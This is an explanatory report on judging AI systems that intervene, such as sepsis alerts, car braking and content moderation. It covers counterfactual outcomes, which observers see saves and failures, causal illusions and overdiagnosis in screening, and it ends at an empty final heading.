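# Judging AI systems that intervene: visible successes and unseen failures

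## What an AI intervention can do, and which results can be observed

Some AI systems act on a danger they predict, or prompt a person to act on it. A car brakes because its software predicts a collision. Hospital software warns a nurse that a patient may soon get worse, and a social media platform removes a post that a classifier scores as harmful. To judge such a system, an evaluator has to compare what happened with what would have happened if the system had acted differently. The evaluator can observe only what happened and has to infer the rest.

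Scientific American's *AI enters the exam room* describes a case at St. Rose Dominican Hospital in Henderson, Nevada. Adam Hart, a nurse, was helping in the emergency department when an ambulance brought in an elderly woman with dangerously low blood pressure. The hospital's AI system flagged her for sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection that staff try to treat early. The charge nurse followed protocol and told Hart to start intravenous fluids. Hart had noticed a dialysis catheter below the patient's collarbone. Her kidneys were not keeping up, so he refused, warning that the fluid could end up in her lungs. A doctor who overheard the argument prescribed dopamine instead, which raises blood pressure without adding fluid.

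The nurse may have averted a disaster, as most people would conclude, but the woman never received the fluids, so nobody saw what they would have done. Nobody knows what would have happened to her without the alert either. Perhaps nothing would have changed, or treatment would have started later. The article does not report whether she had sepsis.

### Defining the intervention and its results

An *intervention* is an action that an AI system takes or prompts because it predicts a bad outcome. The *event* is the outcome that the intervention is meant to prevent, such as a crash, a patient's deterioration or people viewing harmful content.

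Evaluators need to settle both definitions before they count anything. In Henderson, the intervention could be the alert, compared with no alert, or the fluids, compared with dopamine. *Evaluating Prediction Model Impact Using Observational Data* (2026) separates model use, the clinician's decision, the treatment that staff carry out, and the outcome. It then compares care without a model to four kinds of care with one, which differ in whether clinicians strictly follow the recommendation or may modify it, and in whether staff carry out the decision in full or face constraints in doing so. Two hospitals with identical software are running different interventions if a nurse can overrule the alert at one and nobody can at the other.

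Some hospitals have shortened the path from prediction to action. Xi (2026), in *Artificial intelligence (AI)-triggered rapid response notifications were associated with lower mortality*, summarised a study by Nahass and colleagues of an alert that automatically called the rapid response team, the staff who treat patients whose condition is quickly worsening. The alert was associated with fewer inpatient deaths and more frequent team callouts, but these changes may have had other causes. Automatic braking in a car acts on a prediction without a human decision.

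Models also usually predict a stand-in for the event, whichever one the data happen to contain. *Ground(less) Truth* (Guerdan, Wu and colleagues, 2023) gives the examples of the cost of a patient's care standing in for medical need, and annotators' labels standing in for the toxicity of a comment. A platform can cut the number of posts labelled toxic without cutting the number of people who view harmful ones.

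The *counterfactual outcome* is what would have happened in the same case if the system had acted differently. People would usually still have done something. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (Liu, Raji and colleagues, 2025) argues for comparing a system with the practice it replaces or joins, including the discretion of the people already doing the job. A correct alert about a patient, for example, may not change anything if nurses are already treating that patient. UC Davis Health in California piloted BioButton, a chest sensor that tracked vital signs and sent alerts. Melissa Beebe, a nurse there, told Scientific American that with the really sick patients "the nurses were catching it much faster". The hospital dropped the device after the pilot because the alerts offered no clear advantage over existing monitoring.

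With the counterfactual outcome in hand, the possible results are easy to define:

- A *save* is a case in which the event would have happened without the intervention and did not happen with it.
- A *caused harm* is a case in which the event happened with the intervention and would not have happened without it.
- A *needless intervention* is one where no event would have happened anyway. Every caused harm is therefore also a needless intervention.
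- A *failed intervention* was called for but did not prevent the event.
- A *missed case* called for an intervention and got none from the system.

"Called for" means only that the event was coming. Whether anything could have stopped it is a separate matter.

Caused harm in this sense is narrower than harm in general. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) uses a definition from the philosophical literature, under which a decision harms a person if and only if she would have been better off without it. An unnecessary needle at three in the morning counts as harm under this definition, even if the patient never deteriorates. A system can also cause harm just by influencing a person's judgment. *Controlling Counterfactual Harm in Decision Support Systems Based on Prediction Sets* (2024) addresses cases that experts would have got right alone but get wrong with the system's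 help.

### The four response types

Here, the intervention either happens or does not, and so does the event. Y(0) is the outcome without the intervention and Y(1) is the outcome with it, where 1 means that the event happens and 0 means that it does not. Every case then has one of four pairs of values, called its response type. Imai, Shin and colleagues (2026) devised the names below in *Triage Score* for judges deciding whether to require cash bail.

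| Response type | Without intervention, Y(0) | With intervention, Y(1) | If the system intervenes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preventable | 1 (event) | 0 (no event) | Save |
| Backlash | 0 (no event) | 1 (event) | Caused harm |
| Hopeless | 1 (event) | 1 (event) | Failed intervention |
| Safe | 0 (no event) | 0 (no event) | Needless intervention |

*Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (2024) describes an earlier scheme for bail decisions that has only three types and leaves out backlash. Leaving it out may be acceptable when the intervention is jail and the event is a crime committed outside it. In medicine, it would mean assuming that what Hart feared never happens.

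We cannot tell a single case's type from its outcome, because the system either intervenes or doesn't, and we observe only Y(1) or Y(0). Statisticians call this the fundamental problem of causal inference, a phrase that *Individual Causation with Biased Data* (2023) credits to Holland in 1986. Suppose staff treat a patient after an alert. If she stays well, her case is either preventable or safe. If she deteriorates, it is either hopeless or backlash. An untreated patient who deteriorates is preventable or hopeless, and one who stays well is safe or backlash. Each result leaves two possible types, and the intervention makes a difference for only one of them. Treating the same patient differently next week does not help, because her condition will have changed by then.

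Background knowledge can make one type much more likely. If a car brakes itself to a halt a metre short of a pedestrian while the driver is reading a text message, "save" is a very good guess, although the driver might have looked up in time. Hospital stories usually provide less evidence. HCA Healthcare Today, a hospital company's own publication, describes the case of Sabrina Burkdoll, a nurse who became a patient. Her care team called a "code sepsis" after an alert from a system named SPOT, and she survived. But she was also short of breath, with rapidly falling blood pressure, and by her own account "crashing hard", so a nurse at the bedside might well have called the code without the alert.

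Groups are more informative than single cases. By comparing similar groups with and without the intervention, researchers can estimate the average effect, the mean of Y(1) − Y(0). Safe and hopeless cases contribute zero to this average, so it equals the share of backlash cases minus the share of preventable ones. NEJM Journal Watch reported a trial that randomly assigned 74 hospital units, with about 60,000 admissions, to use an early warning system or not. In the units with the system 0.55% of patients died, against 0.95% in the others, or one fewer death for every 250 patients. This is strong evidence that the system helped, but nobody can identify a patient who is alive because of it. *The Probability of Causation* (2017) makes the same point about courtrooms, where epidemiologists testify about groups and the relevance to any individual case is "at best indirect". The average also hides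 the mix of types. As Peña (2023) notes in *On the Probability of Immunity*, 20 fewer events could mean 20 saves and no caused harms, or 30 saves and 10 caused harms.

### Ten thousand patients

In an invented hospital, we can specify facts that real hospitals cannot observe. Of its 10,000 patients, 200 would deteriorate under usual care. An AI system flags 600 patients, including 120 of those 200, and staff treat everyone it flags. Treatment prevents deterioration in 30 of the 120 but not in the other 90. The remaining 480 flagged patients would not have deteriorated, but needless treatment harms 10 of them. The system misses the other 80 of the 200.

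| Patients | Number | Under usual care | With the system | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 30 | Deteriorate | Stay well | Saves |
| Flagged | 90 | Deteriorate | Deteriorate | Failed interventions |
| Flagged | 10 | Stay well | Deteriorate | Caused harms |
| Flagged | 470 | Stay well | Stay well | Needless interventions without caused harm |
| Not flagged | 80 | Deteriorate | Deteriorate | Missed cases |
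| Not flagged | 9,320 | Stay well | Stay well | No intervention, and none called for |
| All | 10,000 | 200 deteriorate | 180 deteriorate | 20 fewer deteriorations |

A warning system might realistically raise five flags for each patient who was really about to deteriorate. *MultiCardioNet*, a paper on predicting deterioration in intensive care, cites a review in which systems using statistical or machine-learning models required 4.9 work-ups per true case, compared with 7.1 for older scoring methods.

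The staff never see that table. What they can compile from their records is much coarser:

| Patients | Deteriorated | Did not deteriorate | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 100 | 500 | 600 |
| Not flagged | 80 | 9,320 | 9,400 |

So no deterioration followed 500 of the alerts, and only 30 of those (6%) were saves. Crediting the system with all 500 greatly overstates its benefit, while dismissing them all as false alarms is closer to the true count but overlooks every patient the system saved. The 10 harms the system caused are among the 100 flagged patients who deteriorated, and nothing marks them as harms. They look like good predictions because each patient got worse after being flagged.

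The 80 missed cases can be observed as deteriorations if someone checks whether an alert came first, but the number that treatment would have saved cannot be observed. If treatment had worked as often for them as it did for the 120, it would have saved 20, though patients the system misses may differ from those it catches.

Hospital staff cannot observe even the overall gain. They count 180 deteriorations, but the 200 expected without the system is a counterfactual, so they need a substitute for it. St. Michael's Hospital in Toronto needed one to evaluate CHARTWatch, a warning system that marked 482 general-medicine patients as high-risk over 19 months. Unity Health Toronto's *CHARTWatch AI tool reduces risk of unanticipated death in hospitalized patients* (2024) reports a non-palliative death rate of 1.6%, against 2.1% before the system arrived. The 2.1% comes from different patients in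 earlier years. The researchers also followed wards without the alerts over the same period, according to *Machine Learning in Causal Effect Estimation and Causal Evaluation of ML‐Enabled Interventions*. This makes the comparison more believable, but not equivalent to a randomised trial.

The invented hospital is also simpler than a real one because each patient's outcome depends only on that patient's own treatment. Elven Mitchell, an intensive care nurse in Modesto, California, told Scientific American that roughly half the alerts from a central monitoring team are false positives, and that checking each one pulls nurses away from patients already flagged as high risk. An alert about one patient can therefore harm another, and a table that sorts patients one by one will not show this harm.

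### Does the system predict well, and does acting on its prediction help?

An evaluator has to assess how well the system predicts separately from how much it helps. In the example, the system flags 120 of the 200 patients who would deteriorate under usual care (60%), and one flag in five is correct. These figures measure prediction. The benefit of acting on the flags is a net 20 deteriorations prevented, or one for every 30 patients treated. If the treatment instead saved nobody and still harmed 10 patients, deteriorations would rise to 210, even though the system's predictions would be just as accurate.

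People often answer one question with evidence about the other. Liu and colleagues cite an outside evaluation of a widely used sepsis model from the health software company Epic. The model missed 67% of patients with sepsis while producing alerts on 18% of all hospitalised patients. Epic told Scientific American that studies in clinical settings found the model improved outcomes. Both statements could be true, because a poor predictor can still do some good through the cases it catches, if staff would otherwise have missed them and the treatment works.

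The opposite mistake is probably more common, and it is built into the way many systems choose their targets. A risk score estimates how likely the event is without an intervention. As Imai and colleagues point out, it doesn't measure how the same person would respond to one. Most of the patients at highest risk may be beyond help, while a moderately ill group would benefit more. Liu and colleagues therefore separate targeting by risk from targeting by expected effect. An institution may have good reasons to put the neediest first, as they acknowledge, but it should at least know which kind of targeting it is using.

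A more accurate model can make outcomes worse for the patients it gets wrong. Zhang, Skalnes and colleagues (2026), in *Bounding the Causal Impact of ML-assisted Decision-Making via Counterfactual Correctness*, base their method on the assumption that clinicians follow a model more readily as its record improves, so that its correct predictions help more and its wrong ones do more harm. This is plausible, but it is an assumption and not a finding.

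Their method also requires that predictions do not alter the truth they are checked against. This is reasonable for a diagnosis, since an alert does not change whether an X-ray shows pneumonia, but not for deterioration, because treatment changes who deteriorates. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) describes such predictions as self-fulfilling or self-negating, and the invented hospital has both kinds. In its records, 100 of 600 flags were correct (17%, against a true figure of 20%) and 100 of 180 deteriorations were flagged (56%, against a true figure of 60%). The recorded figures differ from the true ones because the 30 patients the system saved are recorded as false alarms and the 10 it harmed as correct flags.

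## Who sees which results in cars, hospitals and online platforms

The staff of the hypothetical hospital knew which patients the system had flagged and which of them had deteriorated. Real observers often know less, and each lacks different information.

The table compares four kinds of observer. *Users* drive the car, treat the patient, or read and write posts. *Operators* supply or run the system. *Third parties* are other people the system affects and people who study it from outside. *Regulators* oversee it for the public. Nobody can observe what would have happened otherwise, so the table describes the information each observer normally gets, which usually falls short of proof.

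| Observer | Save | Missed case | Needless intervention | Caused harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cars: driver (user) | A sudden stop and the obstacle ahead | A crash, or a danger the driver handles alone | A sudden stop with nothing ahead | A crash after the car brakes or swerves |
| Cars: manufacturer (operator) | Braking data, sometimes video | A crash, if data or a complaint arrives | Braking data that can look like a save | A crash, if data or a complaint arrives |
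| Cars: the public (third party) | A clip, if somebody posts one | A crash, often with no word on whether the system was on | Very little | A crash, often with no word on its cause |
| Cars: regulator | Usually nothing | Crashes that meet the reporting rules | Complaints from drivers | Crashes that meet the reporting rules |
| Hospitals: clinician (user) | An alert, then a patient who stays well | No alert, and perhaps a deterioration later | An alert, then a patient who stays well | An alert, then a patient who deteriorates |
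| Hospitals: management (operator) | The same, in the records | A deterioration with no alert before it, if someone checks | The same as a save | What looks like a correct alert |
| Hospitals: patient and family (third party) | Treatment and recovery | A deterioration | Extra tests or treatment | A deterioration that looks like the illness |
| Hospitals: regulator | Usually nothing | An incident report, if anyone files one | Usually nothing | An incident report, if anyone recognises the harm |
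| Platforms: reader (user) | Nothing | The harmful post | Nothing | More harmful posts, with no visible link to the removal |
| Platforms: author (user) | The loss of a post, which the author may dispute | A post that stays up | The loss of a harmless post | Perhaps copies of the lost post |
| Platforms: company (operator) | A removal in its logs | Posts that users report or a sample turns up | Appeals, and errors a sample turns up | Very little |
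| Platforms: researcher (third party) | A missing post | A post that is still online | A missing post | Very little |
| Platforms: regulator | Totals from the company | Surveys and complaints | Complaints | Very little |

Caused harm is a narrow category on platforms, because the event the system tries to prevent is people viewing harmful content. Removing a post counts as caused harm only if it leads more people to view such content, for instance by provoking others to repost it. Removing a harmless joke gives its author a real grievance, but it counts as a needless intervention rather than caused harm.

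### Cars

When a car brakes hard just short of a pedestrian, the driver feels the stop and sees the reason for it, and a dashboard camera may have recorded both. Drivers notice a needless stop just as easily. The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) investigated unexpected braking in Teslas because of many complaints, although no crashes had been recorded.

Tesla is also using clips of successful avoidance to support its bid for European approval of Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, a driver-assistance system that steers, brakes and changes lanes while the driver supervises. The supporting file, *Article 39*, includes a video compilation with several last-second avoidances, which the company offers as "qualitative validation" to complement its statistics.

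A clip of the system avoiding a collision in snow shows that it can do so at least once. One such example is enough to refute a claim that a system can never handle some situation. An engineer can also use the clip to study how early the system reacted.

Outsiders cannot tell from Tesla's clips how often the system succeeds, because they don't know how many similar situations Tesla recorded and left out. The European and North American clips come from the company's engineering drivers, and no driver intervenes in any of them. That selection excludes every drive in which a person had to take over, which is where one would look for missed cases. The clips don't show what would have happened without the system. An attentive driver might have braked too, perhaps earlier. A clip that starts late may also leave out how the system's own speed or position helped create the emergency.

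NHTSA's crash file is nearly the opposite of this compilation. Since 2021 the agency has required named companies to report certain crashes. They must report a crash involving a driver-assistance system if the system was on at any point from 30 seconds before the crash until it ended, and if the crash involved a death, a trip to hospital, an airbag deployment or a collision with a pedestrian, cyclist or similar road user. In NHTSA's *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026), the agency declined to widen these rules, partly because reports of "near-misses or successful automated interventions" would add to companies' burden. So the file leaves out near-misses and saves in which the car touched nothing. Senator Markey's office (2026) published a letter in which two senators objected to such gaps. They cited former Tesla data labellers, who described cars nearly hitting children and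 passing school buses that had their stop arms out.

NHTSA's position is reasonable for its stated purpose of early warning of defects. The agency also reads complaints and media reports, and it can ask for more data when it investigates. But companies do not have to report their mileage, so nobody can calculate from this file how often a system fails. Police records also miss many minor crashes. Tesla cites NHTSA estimates that 60% of crashes with only property damage, and 32% of those with injuries, are never reported to the police.

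Some crashes that meet the reporting rules go unreported as well. A company has to report only the crashes it hears about, and Tesla relies heavily on data its cars transmit. NHTSA's *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024), on the agency's investigation of Tesla's Autopilot driver assistance, explains that transmission requires a mobile connection and an antenna that survives the impact. Tesla receives data mostly for crashes that set off airbags or similar devices, and only 18% of police-reported crashes involve an airbag deployment. The investigators found crashes with Autopilot engaged that Tesla had not learned of through transmitted data.

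The most violent crashes are especially likely to destroy the evidence. Koopman's *New Tesla FSD safety data* (2025) mentions several fatal crashes for which Tesla says it never received data because of the damage. After a crash in Handan, China, the company said it had "no way of knowing" whether Autopilot was on, according to material filed with the Oregon Legislature. Tesla did not report a fatal crash of November 2023 until the following June, according to NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026). NHTSA believes that limits in Tesla's internal data and labelling could also have led to under-reporting. The public may hear of a crash without learning that Tesla's system was involved. Electrek found fatal crashes like this by matching Tesla's redacted federal filings to local news.

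The number of missing crashes is unknown, and a reported crash does not necessarily mean the system missed a hazard. NHTSA reviewed 956 crashes in which Autopilot had allegedly been in use, blamed another vehicle for 165 of them and could not classify 131. But when the data were good, they sometimes showed a clear miss. In 59 of the 109 crashes where a Tesla hit something ahead and the timing could be measured, the hazard had been visible for at least five seconds.

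### Hospitals

Clinicians see the alerts a system sends but get no sign when it fails to send one it should have. The absence of an alert may mean that the system scored the patient as low-risk, or that it failed to produce a score because a laboratory result was missing. When a nurse notices the problem without an alert, the patient gets treated and nobody has a particular reason to record that the software missed it.

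The outcome may also occur away from the person who made the decision. An emergency nurse can respond to a sepsis alert at noon and hand the patient over to a ward by three. Ward staff will see if the patient deteriorates that night, but if it happens at home a week later, perhaps only her family or the staff of another hospital will. The nurse may never find out whether following or overruling the alert was right.

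Following a patient until discharge does not show whether an intervention saved the patient or was unnecessary, because staff at the bedside see the same outcome either way. After answering a hundred alerts, a nurse in a hospital like the invented one could reasonably conclude that the software mostly wastes time.

Hospital managers can see more by linking alerts to records of transfers, readmissions and deaths, but they may lose track of patients who later go to another hospital.

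### Platforms

On platforms the pattern partly reverses, because users see the posts that moderation misses but not the ones it removes. Ofcom's *Experiences of hateful content* (2026), a survey by the UK communications regulator, found that 77% of adult internet users had encountered hateful content in the previous year and that 58% saw it every week. Respondents judged for themselves what was hateful, and some of that material may not break any platform's rules. Most respondents in the University of Oxford's *Majority support moderation on social media platforms, global survey shows* believed that hate and intolerance had become unavoidable on social media.

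Tonneau, Thurgood and colleagues (2026), in *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation*, measured more directly how much hate speech Twitter missed. Native speakers labelled 540,000 tweets from a single day in September 2022, using Twitter's policy at the time. Five months later, 80% of the hateful tweets were still online. Only 0.29% of tweets were hateful, but the researchers estimated that a typical user would see one about every two days. Hateful tweets that drew more early engagement were, if anything, less likely to disappear, so those left up tended to have the largest audiences. These figures describe Twitter as it was in 2022, and the company has changed a great deal since then.

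When a platform correctly hides a post, readers have almost nothing to notice. *Filtering Offensive Content Changes Its Visibility but Not User Behavior* (Grüning and Katsaros, 2026) reports two randomised trials on Nextdoor, a social network for neighbours. In the second, software scored posts and comments almost as soon as members wrote them and hid the offensive ones from the newsfeeds of 50,000 people, while another 50,000 saw everything. Views of offensive posts fell by 95%. The filter had no detectable effect on how often people visited or how much they read and wrote, and they wrote no fewer offensive posts themselves.

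Grüning and Katsaros stress that users of such a filter don't know that the platform has acted. The trial measured behaviour, not attitudes, so some members may have found the site more pleasant without changing their behaviour. But there was little to notice, because members of the unfiltered group viewed fewer than 0.1 offensive posts each on average after the trial began. Most of them probably saw none.

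Authors, by contrast, can discover that their own post is gone, and many of them disagree with the decision. *Who Should Set the Standards?* (2025) cites an older survey of 907 Reddit users who had lost posts to moderation. Only 18% considered the removal appropriate, and 37% did not understand the reason for it. People are not impartial about their own posts, so the survey is weak evidence of how many removals were wrong. It does suggest that many correct removals seem needless to the only person who sees them. According to *Lost in Moderation* (2025), wrongful removals can reduce trust in a platform among the creators they affect, and harmful posts left online can reduce it among users who feel less safe. Both groups see few of the platform's successes, so they have little to weigh against these errors.

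Outside researchers can count posts that are still online far more easily than posts that moderators removed. *All That's Happening behind the Scenes* (2022) describes how a removed Reddit post disappears from its community's front page but shows a "[removed]" marker to anyone with the direct link. Outsiders cannot see when a moderator approves a post. On Twitter, Tonneau and colleagues found that about 20% of the hateful tweets in their sample were gone after five months, but some users may have deleted their own. Account suspension, the clearest sign of action by the platform, explained only 8.6%. The tweets were also collected ten minutes after posting, so the sample excludes any that Twitter removed sooner.

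The company sees the most, but it also misses a lot. Moderators at the social network Bluesky usually review only posts that users report or software flags, and *Characterizing Bluesky Content Moderation Service* (2026) found labels on 6 of 27 posts that should have had one. User reports also come from an unusual group. Quint and colleagues (2026) surveyed people who had reported posts to an independent German portal and found that they were older, better educated and more left-leaning than the general population. They had used the portal mainly because they thought the platforms' own reporting and enforcement were ineffective. *Social Media Harm Abatement* (2025) explains that a platform can avoid depending on reports by having trained raters check a random sample of what people view. A company that doesn't know its miss rate has therefore, to some extent, chosen not to measure it.

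### The prevention paradox

A system's successes are not always visible. Successful prevention looks unnecessary because the danger that justified it never appears, which is the popular sense of the *prevention paradox*. The epidemiologist Geoffrey Rose, who popularised the term in the 1980s, instead used it to mean that a measure can bring a large benefit to a population while offering little to each person. Both senses fit the Nextdoor filter. It removed nearly all views of offensive posts, but the typical member had almost nothing to gain and no way of seeing the gain.

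It is easy to see that a system prevented an accident when the danger is already visible and the system acts at the last moment. Earlier interventions are usually harder to notice. A car that slows down because a pedestrian might step out produces no dramatic footage, though it may prevent as many crashes as one that brakes hard at the last moment. Tesla in effect accepts this, because it treats fewer emergency-braking activations as evidence of safety in the same file that shows last-second avoidances. Someone who judged cars by video clips could therefore prefer the one that gets into more emergencies.

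Even a useless system has months without incidents when no danger arises, and the people watching cannot tell whether the system prevented any harm. The paradox therefore does not entitle an operator to claim credit for every month without incidents.

Whether successes or failures are overrepresented therefore depends on the observer. Someone who watches avoidance clips sees mostly successes, a regulator reading crash reports sees almost none, and a reader scrolling through a feed sees only what the moderators left up. Combining their cases does not necessarily fix this. A file of every Tesla clip and NHTSA crash report would still lack the near-misses nobody filmed and the early, gentle interventions nobody noticed.

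## Why people misjudge systems from the cases they see

An observer who reports every case honestly can still misjudge a system, because the success rate among the cases they see depends on more than the system's skill. The psychologists Hillel Einhorn and Robin Hogarth made this argument in 1978 to explain why people who select others, such as employers and admissions officers, stay confident even when their judgments predict very little.

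### How luck can pass for skill

Suppose 100 people apply to a college, and 50 of them would pass the course if they got in. An admissions officer who draws 20 names from a hat will see about 10 of them pass. Other circumstances give other results:

| How the officer chooses | Applicants who would pass unaided | Admitted | Pass | Success rate seen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 50 of 100 | 20 | 10 | 50% |
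| At random | 80 of 100 | 20 | 16 | 80% |
| At random, but tutoring rescues half of those who would fail | 50 of 100 | 20 | 15 | 75% |
| With some skill, for few places | 50 of 100 | 10 | 8 | 80% |
| With the same skill, for many places | 50 of 100 | 50 | 32 | 64% |

An admissions officer with no skill but strong applicants sees the same 80% pass rate as a skilled officer with ten places to fill. The rejected applicants could show the difference, because they would pass as often as the admitted ones if the officer chose at random, but they never take the course. In Einhorn and Hogarth's model, confidence depends on how often a person sees good and bad results and how much each one matters to them. An officer who sees 16 passes out of 20 every year will probably grow more confident each year.

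Warning systems pick out people who seem likely to do badly, so a better system can look worse when judged by how the people it flags fare. In the invented hospital described earlier, staff treated 600 flagged patients and 500 of them (83%) stayed well. Suppose the hospital switches to software that flags 600 patients at random. Only about 12 of them would deteriorate under usual care. If treatment saves and harms patients at the same rates as before, it saves 3 and harms about 12, so 579 (96%) stay well. Anyone who judges by how the treated patients fare will prefer the random software, even though it leads to 9 more deteriorations than having no system at all.

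### Judging a treatment by coincidences

People also make mistakes when they can see every case. *Persistence of Causal Illusions After Extensive Training* describes the standard experiment. Volunteers read about patients with a fictitious disease, one at a time, and learn whether each patient took a fictitious drug and whether they recovered. At the end, the volunteers rate the drug's effectiveness, usually from 0 to 100. The experimenter has made recovery equally likely with and without the drug, so the drug doesn't work, but under some conditions people say that it does.

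Psychologists sort the patients into four cells:

| | Recovered | Did not recover |
|---|---|---|
| Took the drug | A | B |
| Did not take the drug | C | D |

The correct measure of a drug's effect is the recovery rate among patients who take it minus the rate among those who don't, or A/(A + B) − C/(C + D). Suppose 80 of 100 patients recover whether or not they take the drug. If 75 take it, 60 recover after taking it (cell A) and 20 recover without it. If only 25 take it, 20 recover after taking it and 60 recover without it. The difference between the recovery rates is zero both times, but three times as many patients take the drug and recover in the first case. *Illusions of causality*, a review by Matute and colleagues, reports that people see a stronger effect when the supposed cause is present 75% of the time than when it is present 25% of the time, especially if the outcome is also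 common.

A common outcome can by itself mislead people about what caused it. *Bridging the divide between causal illusions* describes an experiment by Alloy and Abramson in which participants pressed a button that had no effect on a green light. They were more likely to overestimate their control when the light came on often. Researchers have studied frequent causes less than frequent outcomes, according to Shankar, Byrom and colleagues (2024) in *On the interchangeability of presentation order for cause and effect*.

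The usual explanation is that people give cell A too much weight. In *Contributions of specific cell information to judgments of interevent contingency*, Wasserman, Dorner and Kao found that participants relied most on cell A, then B, then C, and least on D. This held even for participants who had rated all four cells as equally important. Summarizing the cases in a table does not solve the problem. In *Assessment of an Information Integration Account of Contingency Judgment*, Kao and Wasserman (1993) showed participants cases either one at a time or in a summary table, and many did not use a correct strategy. A model in which people average the evidence fitted about 70% of these participants when they saw single cases and about 80% when they saw the table.

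People's expectations also affect how they weigh cases. In *Multiple Methods for Examining Biased Information Use in Contingency Judgments*, Levin, Wasserman and Kao (1993) found that people who expected a positive relation gave more weight to cell A, the cases where both events occur, than people who expected a negative one. A hospital manager who has just bought a warning system is therefore more likely to give too much weight to its visible successes than a sceptical nurse is.

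Knowing that an intervention has drawbacks can also keep people from overestimating it. People usually overestimate a useless drug when many patients recover by themselves. In *The Lack of Side Effects of an Ineffective Treatment*, participants who knew that the drug had side effects gave it less often and did not overestimate it. If this carries over to AI, people are most likely to overestimate interventions that seem to have no downside for the person ordering them, such as an extra blood test or the removal of a stranger's post.

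Hospital staff work under conditions close to the worst ones tested in these experiments. Almost all patients stay well, and staff who think mainly about flagged patients see an intervention in almost every case. They also lack information that the volunteers had, because cells A and B alone are not enough to calculate the difference.

But the experiments mostly concern outcomes that appear, like a recovery or a light coming on, whereas prevention aims to stop something from happening. People may therefore overrate different things depending on what they watch for. A nurse who watches for recoveries will probably overrate the treatment, while one who watches for deteriorations will remember those that followed an alert and may overrate the software's predictions.

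### The popularity paradox in cancer screening

Doctors have argued about this problem in breast cancer screening for decades. *Overdiagnosis* means finding a cancer that would never have caused symptoms or death. An overdiagnosed woman has treatment she did not need, does well, and naturally believes that the mammogram saved her. In *New study lowers estimate of lives saved by breast screening* (Yee, 2011), Welch, a physician who studies screening, says, "The more overdiagnosis we do, the more survivors there are". These grateful survivors' stories encourage more screening. Angela Raffle and Muir Gray called this the *popularity paradox* in a 2007 textbook.

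*The paradox of popularity in mammography screening and quaternary prevention* (Tesser, 2023) cites public-health leaflets from England, Brazil and Canada that assume screening overdiagnoses three women for each death it prevents. All four women go through diagnosis, treatment and recovery, and none of them can tell which one the screening saved.

Tesser argues that clinicians get the same one-sided feedback. A false positive ends in good news, and the relief when a biopsy finds nothing hides the fact that the biopsy was unnecessary. The many early cancers also make advanced ones seem rarer than they are. This is plausible, but Tesser found no studies of what clinicians conclude from their experience. The review *Do health professionals know about overdiagnosis in screening* reports that some health professionals don't regard overdiagnosis as a harm and a few consider it beneficial, but they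 may have reached those views for other reasons.

### How many of these women did screening save?

In 2011 Welch and Brittney Frankel estimated the chance that screening saved the life of a woman whose cancer it found. The Vermont Health Care Innovation Project's *Quality and Performance Measures Work Group Meeting Agenda* (2014) reprints their paper for a discussion of whether to use breast cancer screening as a measure of health-care quality. A member of the state's health care board had warned that such a measure might lead to overscreening.

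The calculation needs only a few numbers. For every 100,000 American women aged 50:

1. About 2,990 will receive a breast cancer diagnosis in the next ten years. Screening finds 64% of these cancers, or about 1,910.
2. About 990 women will die of breast cancer in the next twenty years.
3. If screening has already cut these deaths by 20%, then about 1,240 women (990 ÷ 0.8) would have died without it.
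4. Screening therefore prevents about 250 deaths. Dividing 250 by 1,910 gives 13%.

Screening saves the lives of about one in eight women whose cancer it detects. The others include women who were overdiagnosed, women who would have done just as well with later treatment, and women who die of the cancer anyway. In this report's terms, the first two groups had needless interventions and the third had failed ones.

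The estimate depends most on the assumed 20% reduction in deaths. If the reduction is 5%, the chance that screening saved a woman whose cancer it found falls to 3%, and if it is 25%, the chance rises to 17%. Welch and Frankel preferred reductions of 5% to 10%, because treatment had improved and women were reporting lumps sooner, so they put the true chance "well below 10%". Tesser cites clinical trials that suggest a reduction of 10% to 15%, which gives a chance of roughly 6% to 9%. Screening would have to cut deaths by about half to have saved even half of the women whose cancers it found. The conclusion that most of them do not owe their lives to screening therefore holds across a wide range of assumptions.

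Several of the other assumptions favour screening. The calculation counts benefits for ten years after a ten-year course of screening, and counting them for only five years lowers the 13% to 9%. The calculation also assumes that every woman attends, which exaggerates the number who would have died without screening. Other errors could make the benefit look too small. The 64% comes from a survey of patients, and if screening really found only half of all cancers, the 13% would become 17%. The method would also underestimate the benefit if breast cancer were becoming more common.

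The 1,910 women include some who later die of their cancer, but only the living can tell their stories, so a survivor's chance of having been saved is somewhat higher than 13%. In the invented hospital, likewise, the system saved 5% of all the patients it flagged but 6% of the flagged patients who stayed well.

An earlier calculation, in *What is the point*, gave an even lower figure for younger women. It considers 2,000 women aged 40 and assumes that screening reduces deaths by 10%. Over 15 years, about 51 of these women develop a cancer that screening could detect, and repeated mammograms save one of them.

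Welch and Frankel's critics mostly disputed what the number means. Healio's *Mammography appears unlikely to save a woman's life* (2011) includes a reply by Leslie Montgomery, who directed a breast cancer programme. Montgomery considered 13% high, since patients often accept chemotherapy for a reduction in mortality of only a few percentage points. Doctors also can't tell in advance which cancers are harmless, and finding a cancer early can spare a woman harsher treatment, a benefit that a count of deaths leaves out. These are good reasons to value screening, but they don't make it likely that a mammogram saved a particular survivor's life. Montgomery also doubted that women believe a mammogram saved them, and said they credit their treatment instead. But they would have been treated after a later diagnosis too, so it's still unclear what the earlier diagnosis added.

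Researchers disagree much more widely about how many women screening harms. Welch and Frankel cite estimates of two to ten women overdiagnosed for every death avoided. Cancer Research UK's *Twice as many lives saved than overdiagnosed by breast screening* (2010) reports a study, which the charity helped to fund, that found that screening prevented two deaths for every woman overdiagnosed. The highest of these ratios is twenty times the lowest. If the study is right, overdiagnosis produces far fewer of the grateful survivors than Welch believes, but many of the other survivors could still be women whom doctors would have cured after a later diagnosis.

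The paradox depends on needless interventions looking like saves. A warning system with a lower alert threshold will lead clinicians to treat more patients who were never in danger, and nearly all of them will do well. If those patients seemed ill at the time, people will credit the system with saving them, whereas a car that brakes for an empty road will get no credit because the braking was plainly needless.

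### When a visible error outweighs a better record

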